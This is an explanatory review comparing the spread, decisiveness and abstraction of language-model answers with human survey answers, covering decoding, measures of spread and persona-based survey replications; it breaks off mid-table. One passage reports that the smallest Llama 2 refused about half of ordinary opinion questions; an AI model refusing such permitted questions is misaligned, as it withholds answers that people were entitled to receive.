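# How Language Model Answers Differ from Human Answers in Variety, Decisiveness and Abstraction

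## What is compared when a model and a human sample answer the same question

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree in one word, and about 95% of the answers were "oak". When American undergraduates listed trees for a psychology study around 2004, 31% put oak first. The two figures are a rough guide to the size of the gap, because each student wrote down as many trees as came to mind, while the models gave one word per answer.

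A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers who put the same question to models and to people compare the models' answers with a human response distribution, meaning the shares of a human sample that give each possible answer. They report that model answers vary less than human answers, and that models commit to an answer on many forced-choice questions where people waver. Critics also complain that models write free-text answers in generalities where a person would mention a particular dog or bad job. The evidence for the loss of variety is strong. The evidence for greater decisiveness depends on the format of the question, and the evidence for generality is thin.

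### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The study found that", it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of others. A sampling routine then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

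If a survey question asks for a single letter, the model's whole answer can be one draw. The probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" at that position are then the model's response distribution for the question. A researcher can read them directly if the provider exposes them, or estimate them by asking the question many times. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probability of "A" then depends on that reasoning, so the practical method is to ask the question repeatedly.

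Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula. If p(x) is the model's probability for token x and t is the temperature, the routine draws from

q(x) = p(x)^(1/t) / Σ p(y)^(1/t),

where the sum runs over all tokens y. At t = 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the likely tokens gain, and at 0 the routine always takes the most likely one, which is known as greedy decoding. Above 1 the distribution flattens.

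Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 95% to "oak", 4% to "maple" and 1% to "pine". A temperature of 0.5 raises oak to 99.8%, while a temperature of 2 makes the answers noticeably more varied, with oak at about 76%, maple at 16% and pine at 8%. But if the model starts with 99.99% on oak and the rest on maple, a temperature of 2 still leaves oak at 99%. Temperature also never changes the order of the options, so it cannot make maple the most likely answer.

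Brousse and Radpour (2026) encountered the second situation in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*. They asked 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 70B to rate how able a person seems, from 1 to 5, in sentences with "even" or "only" about tasks such as baking a cake. People rated the "only" sentences 4.31 on average, while the model rated every one of them 5 in all 20 runs of each prompt at a temperature of 1. On a subset of the sentences, its ratings stayed highly stable at temperatures up to 2.

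Experimenters can no longer always control the temperature. Barolo notes that GPT-5 does not accept a temperature setting, and OpenRouter (2026), a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. Requesting a temperature of 0 did not reduce variation in 47 of the 105 models in Parikh's study. The temperature that a study reports may therefore not be the one that produced its answers.

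### Base models and assistants

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

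Post-training is the set of training stages that turn a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers token by token. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, learned from roughly 13,000 examples written by people; later models often use millions, many of them machine-made. In the next stage, preference optimisation, human or automated raters compare answers to the same prompt, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict the raters' choices and scores the model's answers during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics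 and code, where a program can check the result.

These stages have different targets, which can affect how varied a model's answers are. A base model learns to predict text by many writers, including their disagreements. SFT narrows the source to a chosen set of answers. Lambert explains that preference optimisation works on whole responses and teaches the model which are better. An answer's score does not ordinarily depend on how often the model has already given it.

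### One question, three differences

In an invented example, a survey asks, "Your neighbour's dog barks every night. Would you talk to the neighbour or complain to the council? You may answer 'not sure'. Give a reason." Of 100 people, 55 would talk, 30 would complain and 15 are not sure. One person writes that the neighbour swore at them the last time they knocked on his door. A model given the same question 100 times answers "talk" every time and gives the reason that open communication is the best way to resolve conflicts.

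This model differs from the human sample in all three ways. Its answers are less varied (homogenisation). It commits to one option where people hesitate, abstain or answer inconsistently (decisiveness). It answers with general principles and categories where people name particular things, events and experiences (abstraction). Other models could show only one of these differences, as these invented results illustrate.

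| Who answers | Talk | Complain | Not sure | Typical reason | Difference from the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 55 | 30 | 15 | "Last time I knocked he swore at me." | |
| Model A, 100 times | 100 | 0 | 0 | "Open communication resolves conflicts." | Homogenised, decisive, abstract |
| Model B, 100 times | 0 | 0 | 100 | "Both approaches have merits." | Homogenised and abstract, but less decisive |
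| Model C, 100 times | 65 | 35 | 0 | "My sister's beagle stopped once she knew." | Decisive |
| Model D, 100 times | 55 | 30 | 15 | "Good relations rest on mutual respect." | Abstract |

Model C made up a sister, but its answer is still concrete, because abstraction depends on what an answer mentions, whether or not it is true. Model A would match the human sample perfectly in a study that compared only the modal answer, the most common answer in a set, because "talk" is also the most common answer among the people.

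Homogenisation and decisiveness are the easiest pair to confuse. If 50 people choose to talk and 50 to complain, the sample is divided, but every person in it may be quite certain. A model that says "talk" 100 times is more uniform than the sample, but this doesn't show that it is more decisive than a single person. To show that, a study needs to measure hesitation in individuals, for example by offering a "not sure" option or asking the same people again. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared models' advice on everyday dilemmas with the choices of ten people per dilemma. The prompt required the models to commit to one course of action and not recommend both. This design works well for comparing variety, but it can reveal little about hesitation because the instruction was meant to suppress it.

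### What a set of model answers stands for

A hundred human answers normally come from a hundred people, but a hundred model answers can come from one model asked a hundred times, one model playing a hundred characters, or a hundred models. Studies use all three arrangements, and a result from one does not apply to the others.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly measures within-model spread, the variation in its answers. These answers reflect only that model's own probabilities. Brousse and Radpour describe the variation between runs as noise around a single fixed judgment, whereas variation between people reflects real differences in how they understand a sentence. The amount of noise varies widely between models. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, sampled several models at a temperature of 1 and found that GPT-5.2 reached 72% of the human variability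 on its items, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. Even at 100%, the runs would not be equivalent to a population, because no run has an age, a political party or a past that could explain its answer.

Persona prompts are meant to supply those. A persona prompt instructs the model to answer as a person with stated traits. The answers to many such prompts form a simulated sample, also called a silicon sample, which stands in for a group of human respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses a typical version, in which the model receives a demographic profile and a survey question and must return one answer. It also tries a prompt that asks for a probability for every option, which produces a forecast of how people answer rather than a set of answers. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) likewise argues that a model's picture of a population should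 come from adding up many simulated individuals, each consistent with itself, rather than from one set of samples that contradict each other.

Answers in a simulated sample vary both between kinds of persona and within each kind, and the total variation can hide an error in either. Suppose 40 of 50 Democrats answer yes to a question and 40 of 50 Republicans answer no, so the overall split is 50 to 50. A model that answers yes for every Democratic persona and no for every Republican one produces the same split, but it leaves out the ten people in each party who disagreed with their party's majority.

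Asking many models the same question once each measures cross-model convergence, the tendency of different models to give the same answer. The answers represent what a person would see when switching between assistants. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured this separately from within-model spread, using a single answer from each of ten models for convergence and 20 answers from each model for spread. The oak figure mixes the two because it pools eight answers from most of the 105 models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) looked for repetition both within and between models in longer texts by more than 70 models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute how much it found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They attribute much of the measured similarity to the texts' shared prompt, though some remains after they allow for that.

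### How the comparison began

The idea of a simulated sample goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023). They used data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, to write a short first-person backstory for each respondent that included details such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then recorded the probability that GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020, would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with one candidate or the other.

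Argyle and colleagues reasoned that the people who wrote GPT-3's training text are not representative of voters, but that this need not matter if the backstories are representative. The share of votes is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B), where B is a backstory. The survey supplies P(B), the mix of people, so the model only has to supply P(V | B), how people of each kind vote. To do this, the model needs what they called algorithmic fidelity, which means that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model must mirror those in the human groups.

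GPT-3 predicted vote choice well. It put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the respondents, at 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and at 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. Its predictions matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans in each of the three years, but only 53% to 62% of pure independents, which suggests that its accuracy depended heavily on the party labels in the backstories. For these person-by-person comparisons, Argyle and colleagues rounded each probability to a definite vote, so a persona with a 51% chance of voting for a candidate counted the same as one with a 99% chance. The agreement rates therefore don't measure whether GPT-3 was uncertain in the cases where voters were.

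Argyle and colleagues also reported that GPT-3 reproduced the pattern of associations between a dozen survey answers, but later results have been less encouraging. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeated that test under different settings that a researcher could reasonably choose, and got correlations with the human pattern from .23 to .84. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used a much newer model, GPT 5.4, and still found meaningful divergence from human samples.

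Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, moved the comparison from voting to opinion in general. They assembled OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center polls. They then compared the probabilities that nine models gave to the answer letters with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only slightly closer to that group's. Text-davinci-003, a model trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option.

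All nine models were superseded long ago, so these results are a historical baseline and not a guide to current systems. The procedure has outlasted the models, and within months *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) described it as the de facto standard for surveying a model. Other researchers prefer to let the model write its answer and then classify the text. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, warn that the two methods can give different results for the same model.

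## How the differences are measured

In a hypothetical survey on how much people trust their neighbours, half answer "a lot", 30% "some" and 20% "not much". A model given the same question many times answers "a lot" 90% of the time and "some" 10% of the time. The model's answers vary less, but researchers use several measures of how much less, and these can disagree.

### Five measures on one question

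Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the options. If p is the share of answers that an option receives, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all options. Entropy is 0 bits when every answer is the same. With three options it peaks at 1.58 bits, when each gets a third of the answers. The people score 1.49 bits and the model 0.47. Dividing by the maximum gives the normalised entropy (0.94 and 0.30), which allows comparisons between questions with different numbers of options. Raising 2 to the power of H gives an effective number of options, about 2.8 for the people and 1.4 for the model.

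The SD ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means equal spread. It only works for options with a natural order, which the researcher numbers 1, 2 and 3, assuming the steps between them are equal. With this numbering, the standard deviation is 0.78 for the people and 0.30 for the model, which gives a ratio of 0.38.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the people's shares for each answer, here ½(0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.40. This means that 40% of the model's answers would have to change for its shares to match the people's.

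Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, which is 70/20/10 in this example. It equals the entropy of the average minus the average of the two entropies, 1.16 − 0.98 = 0.18 bits. Zero means identical distributions and 1 bit means no overlap. Unlike the older Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can, it never becomes infinite when a model never gives an answer that some people give. The same calculation with natural logarithms gives 0.12, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

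Wasserstein distance is the average distance answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. To turn the people's distribution into the model's, 20% of answers must move from "not much" to "some" and 40% from "some" to "a lot", an average of 0.6 steps per answer.

Two more invented models show what each measure misses.

| Who answers | Shares (%) | Entropy (bits) | SD ratio | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (bits) | Wasserstein (steps) |
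|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50/30/20 | 1.49 | | | | |
| Narrow model | 90/10/0 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Mirrored model | 20/30/50 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Polarised model | 60/0/40 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Entropy and the SD ratio measure only spread. They give the mirrored model a perfect result because it has lost no spread, even though most of its answers express distrust of neighbours and most people's express trust. The three distances reflect both lost spread and a shifted average. The narrow and mirrored models are each 0.6 steps from the people in Wasserstein distance, which is exactly the shift in their average answer. A large distance is therefore not evidence of homogenisation unless the study also reports a measure of spread.

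The polarised model shows why one measure of spread may not be enough. Its entropy is lower than the people's because it never gives the middle answer, but its standard deviation is higher because its remaining answers sit at the two ends of the scale. Of the two measures, only the SD ratio depends on the order of the options.

Researchers usually choose a distance measure to suit the question. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used total variation for vote choice, where the options have no order, and Wasserstein distance for agreement scales. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Korean shoppers in an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodles, and added artificial reference predictors. One always predicted the brand chosen most often under a given promotion. It therefore got every modal answer right, but its Jensen–Shannon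 divergence was 0.216, against 0.074 for a predictor that used the overall brand shares regardless of promotion.

The distance can also be small when a model's answers have lost all their spread. In the same experiment, four models predicted that every shopper would buy noodles under every promotion, yet their divergence from the human answers was 0.025, because about 95% of the shoppers said they would buy. Questions on which people nearly agree are poor tests of homogenisation, since there is little variety to lose.

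All five measures need a fixed set of answers. To use them on free text, researchers must first sort the answers into categories. Otherwise, they can compare the texts by embedding similarity (how close the numerical representations of their meanings are) or by a surprisal score (how improbable a text is according to a model), but researchers disagree about what those two scores measure.

### Disagreement between people and hesitation within a person

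None of these measures can distinguish a divided population from an undecided one. A poll would show the same 50/50 split in a town where half the people firmly support a new road and half firmly oppose it as in one where everyone answers by tossing a coin.

The algebra shows what the poll leaves out. Suppose person i would answer yes with probability pᵢ, and the average of these probabilities is P. Then

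P(1 − P) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ.

The left side is the total variation in the answers, which a poll can measure. On the right side, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) reflects hesitation within people, and the variance of pᵢ reflects disagreement between them. The total is 0.25 in both towns, but it comes entirely from disagreement in the town of firm opponents and entirely from hesitation in the town of coin-tossers.

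Asking everyone the same question again separates the firm opponents from the coin-tossers. The chance that a person repeats their answer is 1 minus twice the hesitation term, so 100% of the firm opponents would repeat their answers, but only 50% of the coin-tossers would. A weakness of human retests is that people may remember their first answer and stick to it. A model in a new conversation normally doesn't remember its earlier answer.

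*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, ran a retest of this kind, putting each question to each model 33 times, 12 of them with the options in reversed order. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same. This suggests that the models' answers are firm, but showing that models are more decisive than people would require a human retest on the same questions.

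Another approach is to let respondents abstain. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared models with three human annotators on questions about court opinions, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as one of the options. Models chose that option more often on questions that divided the annotators. For most models, the most common way to disagree with the annotators was to choose "Unknown/Hard to Say" rather than the opposite answer, so models in this format were, if anything, less decisive than people.

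Offering an option to abstain introduces its own artefacts. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested 1,402 ambiguous questions, rotating the options of each into three different orders. The order barely changed how often the model abstained overall, but on 7.8% of the questions it alone determined whether the model answered or abstained. A midpoint on a scale can similarly attract answers. According to *QSTN* (2025), a paper on software for giving questionnaires to models, 67% of the models tested chose the middle category significantly more often when a five-point scale included one, and 89% did so on an eleven-point scale.

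Researchers can also ask people and models how confident they are. This is easy, but a model's stated confidence is also a generated answer, and it means little unless the model repeats its high-confidence choices more often than its low-confidence ones.

### One model against many people

The same algebra supports an objection to comparing a model's spread of answers with a population's. A single model without personas has only one probability of answering yes, so it has no disagreement term, and any variation in its answers counts as hesitation. The comparison therefore sets one respondent's hesitation against the hesitation and disagreement of many. Brousse and Radpour make this point when they call the variation between runs noise. On this view, a model that gives the same answer 100 times is like one person who has made up their mind, and the lack of variation is not a shortcoming.

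A variant of the objection treats each model answer as an average. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (2024) offers this as a possible reason why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the plausibility of sentences with far less variance than people did. If human ratings have variance σ² and each model rating is the average of N of them, the model's ratings have variance σ²/N, so dividing the human variance by the model's gives an estimate of N. For the neighbour question, this is 0.61/0.09, or about seven people. But an average of seven people's answers should fall near the human mean of 1.7, and the narrow model's mean is 1.1. Averaging could therefore explain a model's low variance when its mean matches the human mean, but not when the model concentrates its answers on the most popular option.

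In reply to the main objection, Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that people who ask their friends for advice hear from many different advisers. If millions of people instead ask one assistant that always recommends the same side of a divisive dilemma, it nudges them all in the same direction. The researchers treat the comparison as a diagnostic and do not argue that an assistant should draw its advice from the distribution of human opinion. Users also value consistent answers, which is a reason for a single model to repeat itself but not for models from different companies to agree, so the objection is weaker against cross-model convergence. Parikh separates repetition within a model from agreement between models by also giving each model one vote, its most frequent answer, just as each person contributes one.

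This reply supports claims about the range of answers that users encounter, but not claims about decisiveness. The objection has little force against simulated samples, because they are meant to stand in for many people.

### Noise in the human benchmark

Some of these studies use very small human samples, and small samples show more agreement than the populations they come from. If a population is evenly split between two options and a researcher asks ten people, the sample splits 5–5 only 25% of the time. It splits 6–4 in 41% of cases, 7–3 in 23%, and 8–2 or more unevenly in 11%. Agreement is often measured as the average share of a sample choosing its more popular option, which in this example is about 62% rather than 50%.

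| People asked | Average agreement when the population is evenly split |
|---|---|
| 6 | 66% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 51% |

Entropy also comes out too low in small samples. If a population is evenly split between two answers, the entropy is 1 bit, but samples of ten people give 0.92 bits on average. Three annotators who each toss a coin will all agree a quarter of the time.

This bias makes people look more alike than they are, so by itself it leads a study to understate homogenisation. The way researchers select questions can lead them to overstate it. When 70% of a population prefers one option, a sample of ten people splits 5–5 about 10% of the time. If researchers select questions on which ten people split evenly, the wider population will have a majority preference on some of them, and a model that consistently sides with the majority will look more homogenised than it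 is. Researchers can avoid this by using one half of the human sample to choose the questions and the other half to measure agreement.

Taubenfeld and colleagues had ten annotators per dilemma and treated agreement of at least 80% as high consensus. With so few annotators, a dilemma on which people are evenly split has an 11% chance of reaching that threshold. Ten models choosing at random would show 62% agreement on average, but the lowest cross-model agreement in the study was 83%, well above what chance would produce.

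Running a model more times doesn't improve the human data it is compared with. In *CogGym*, raising the number of runs of one model from 5 to 50 made no material difference to how well it predicted human answers. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) ran each of six models ten times and compared the answers with those of six security professionals. They reported that the models' answers varied less, but six people give only a rough idea of how much security professionals disagree.

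### Reading the model's answer

The model's shares depend on how the researcher extracts them. The quickest method is to read the probabilities of the answer letters at the first token. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable letter with the written answer for six assistants, all now outdated, on 414 opinion questions. The two differed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest.

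Part of the mismatch came from replies that open with a word such as "Sure", and part from refusals. In its written replies, the smallest Llama 2 refused to answer about half the questions, but its letter probabilities could still be read as an opinion. The probabilities also shifted easily with the prompt. When the prompt included a sample answer, "C", the first-token method gave C as the largest Llama 2's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt.

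Ahnert and colleagues tested eight methods of getting answers from language models. They used ten open-weight models and generated 32 million simulated responses about politics in the United States and Germany. They reversed the order of the options or changed their labels, then measured how well each method's answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the larger models, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to write one of the permitted options, and 0.76 when it answered freely and the text was classified afterward.

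The measured gap between models and people also depended on the method. For the 2025 German election, forced choice reduced the total variation distance by 0.29 relative to first-token probabilities, but for the 2016 American election it made no significant difference. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities. Models matched groups of voters well when asked to state a whole distribution of answers, but that is a different task from answering a question.

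Free-form answers have to be classified, often by a second model. Taubenfeld and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to decide which of two actions a piece of advice recommended, with a neutral category for refusals. They checked 100 cases by hand and found no errors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

Judges vary in accuracy. Wang and colleagues got 35% accuracy from a small model with no examples, and 99% after training it on 1,000 labelled answers. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) found that model-based extraction was right 77% to 97.5% of the time, while a simple pattern-matching rule made no mistakes on their validation set. Judging errors can make answers look more varied than they are. If a model always answers yes and a judge misclassifies 5% of its answers, they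 appear to have an entropy of 0.29 bits instead of 0.

### Option order and wording

In 2023, two studies cast doubt on much of the early survey work. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income. They shuffled which answer was labelled A and measured each model's "A-bias", the probability that it chose option A minus the 1/k expected of an unbiased model with k options. All the models had a substantial bias.

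They then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. Base models' averaged answers were close to uniform on every question, with a normalised entropy of about 1. In the census, how evenly the answers are spread depends on the question. People divide almost evenly by sex, but most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Assistants varied more from question to question than base models did, but even GPT-4, the model most similar to the census, was closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

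This also suggested a simpler explanation for some results by Santurkar and colleagues. They had found that base models' answers were closest to those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and these are the groups whose answers are spread most evenly across the options.

The models' answers had more entropy than people's in these results, but this does not necessarily contradict homogenisation, because shuffling the answer options can raise entropy. A model that always picks the first option, regardless of its content, has an entropy of 0 bits if the order is fixed and 1.58 bits if the researcher shuffles three options. High entropy after shuffling is evidence of human-like variety only if the model also gives varied answers within each order.

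*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on changes in wording and format that are known to sway people, and on changes such as typos that normally do not. No model reproduced the human pattern for all five biases examined. All nine changed their answers significantly after at least some of the changes that people normally ignore.

Later studies confirm that the order of answer options matters, but disagree about which position models favor. Rupprecht and colleagues gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, asking each version of a question 25 times. Every model chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, with increases ranging from 5% to about twentyfold. Reversing the options left the answer distribution unchanged on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and on none for the smallest Llama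 model. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the conflicting findings and concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is not.

The strongest recent models appear much less sensitive to the order of options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of law school admission questions changed 0.5% to 6.2% of answers from frontier models such as GPT-5, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. Those questions have correct answers, which helps a capable model answer consistently, so the result may not carry over to questions of opinion.

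There is also some evidence of position bias on questions of judgement. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose 29,580 times between five policy options shown in random order. It picked the first position 22.1% of the time and the others 18.8% to 20.0%, a statistically clear but small departure from 20% each. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* also found mostly small effects, except in GPT-5-mini, which leaned towards the first option by 16 percentage points when it restated its view openly and towards the last by 23 points in a yes/no format. The bias can therefore change direction within a single model.

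Studies usually correct for bias from the order of the answer options by varying the order and pooling the answers. This removes the bias from the average but adds spread. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the response scale moved mean answers by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1, and reversed it for half of the samples to handle this. Pooling two halves whose means differ by 0.20 produces a standard deviation of 0.10 even if the model's answers are identical within each half. A study of homogenisation should therefore calculate the spread separately for each order before averaging.

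### Scoring abstraction

Abstraction is harder to measure because it has to be scored from a text's wording. The two reasons in the barking-dog example, "Last time I knocked he swore at me" and "Open communication resolves conflicts", are easy to tell apart, but longer answers usually mix concrete and abstract sentences.

One method measures abstraction by averaging the concreteness ratings of an answer's words. Psychologists have asked people to rate tens of thousands of English words from abstract to concrete, with "banana" scoring high and "justice" low. The ratings apply to words out of context, so "Build bridges with your neighbour" scores as fairly concrete because of the word "bridges", though it is general advice.

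A word's depth in a concept hierarchy such as WordNet measures its specificity. "Beagle" sits below "dog", which sits below "animal". Depth separates "beagle" from "dog", while concreteness ratings hardly do, since people can picture both. Some branches have more levels than others, so depths are not fully comparable across topics.

Counts of names, dates, places and events come closer to what abstraction means here, and software can produce them. But software that looks for proper names will miss "my sister's dog". Human coders can catch such references if they follow a written criterion, such as "the answer mentions a particular person, event or experience". Coding is slow, needs at least two coders so that their agreement can be checked, and works best when the coders cannot tell which answers a model wrote.

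Length affects all of these scores, which matters because assistants often write far more than people do.

| Measure | Effect of a longer text |
|---|---|
| Average word concreteness | More stable, but a single anecdote counts for less |
| Depth in a concept hierarchy | Average depth behaves likewise; the deepest word tends to get deeper |
| Human coding for any particular detail | More chances for one to appear |
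| Number of names and events | The total tends to rise, but the rate per 100 words may fall |

Suppose a person writes 20 words that mention one event and a model writes 200 words that mention two. The model's answer is more concrete by total count, but the person's is more concrete per 100 words, with five events to the model's one. If a study reports only one of these figures, its conclusion depends on which one it reports.

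People and models can be asked for answers of the same length, but the limit may change what a model mentions. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) inferred which values ten models favoured from their short decisions and, separately, from longer answers containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. People and models therefore need the same length limit from the start, because shortening a long answer afterwards does not show what the model would have written in one sentence.

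Nair and Wang also had GPT-4o score how specific each argument was. GPT-4o arranged the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and more specific points below, and the score was the length of the longest path from top to bottom. Models argued less specifically for the values they favoured more strongly. The study scored no human texts, so it cannot show whether models are more abstract than people. Its measure also differs from concreteness, because an argument can have several levels of general principles without mentioning an event.

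## Survey replications in which models answer as members of the public

Surveys are well suited to testing for homogenisation because they record how thousands of people answered the same question and who those people were. In a replication, researchers write persona prompts from the respondents' recorded traits and compare the simulated sample with the human one. The average answers are often close, but the simulated sample usually doesn't closely match the spread of human answers, the correlations between them, or the answers of particular people.

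### The first strong evidence

In 2023, political scientists prompted ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to answer as each of 7,530 people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies (ANES) in 2016 or 2020. The prompts gave each person's age, sex, race, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The model then rated 16 groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers ran each persona 30 times, which produced 3.6 million ratings.

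Every simulated mean lay within one standard deviation of the human mean, a lenient test, and the groups ranked in largely the same order. But the simulated ratings varied less than people's, especially for racial and religious groups. Human partisans rated their own party about 55 points above the other, with a standard deviation of 31.4. For simulated partisans, the gap was about 60 points and the standard deviation was 16.1, an SD ratio of 0.51.

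An error of this kind can make a study planned with simulated data far too small. Suppose a researcher wants a 99% chance of detecting that the gap between the parties has grown since 2012, when it was 47 points. The researcher would need 33 partisans based on the simulated answers, but roughly 300 based on the human answers. The required sample is proportional to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the change in the gap. The smaller spread of the simulated answers alone accounts for a factor of almost four, and their exaggerated gap accounts for the rest.

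*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) also found low variance in models' answers on every topic it examined, this time using questions from the World Values Survey. The answers were also strongly biased, but the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. This is evidence against the popular explanation that models repeat the opinions of whichever social group wrote most of their training text. If they did, their errors should lean towards the same group on every topic.

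### Near-unanimous subgroups

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, studied much narrower groups. (*Das Man* is Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose views people adopt without reflection.) They combined sex, race, education and religion into 395 personas, each matching at least one respondent in the 2020 ANES. GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 then answered two questions as each persona: when the law should permit abortion, and what the government should do about unauthorised immigrants. Li and colleagues used the models' token probabilities to estimate how each group would split.

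On abortion, a single answer took more than 95% of responses in 40% of the human groups, but in 80% of the groups simulated by GPT-4 and by the largest Llama. The two smaller Llama models were close to the human figure, at 40% and 30%. On immigration, a single answer was this dominant in 30% of the human groups and in nearly all the simulated groups for every model except the smallest Llama.

The human figures are almost certainly too high, though, because small samples overstate agreement and the average group contained only 16 people. Two answers to the abortion question drawn at random from the same group matched 70% of the time when every group counted equally, but only 44% of the time when groups were weighted by their share of the population. This bias strengthens the result for GPT-4 and makes the smaller Llama models' similarity to the survey weak evidence of human-like variety. The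 exact model shares are also somewhat uncertain, because Ahnert and colleagues found that token probabilities are an unstable measure of a model's opinion.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the simulated answers of subgroups combine to give those of the whole sample, as the answers of men and women do in a real survey. When the personas specified up to three traits, the dominant abortion answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that a woman should always be able to choose. When the personas also specified religion, the dominant answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Half the human respondents chose the first answer and 23% the second. A researcher could therefore have obtained either result by choosing how many traits to include.

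### Spread in four datasets

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports the broadest measurement, using simulated answers from four public datasets, all placed on a scale from 0 to 100. SocSci210 gathers 210 social science experiments. In Twin-2K-500, 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions about themselves, and the "Megastudy" put new questions to people from the same pool. The fourth dataset contains the answers GPT-3 gave for ANES respondents in the original work by Argyle and colleagues.

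| Dataset | Model | People simulated | Items | Median SD ratio | Items with less spread than human answers | Items with fewer answer categories in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on other experiments | 55,751 | 556 | 0.49 | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 2,057 | 49 | 0.58 | 83.7% | 93.9% |
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 1,728 | 133 | 0.63 | 94.7% | 99.2% |
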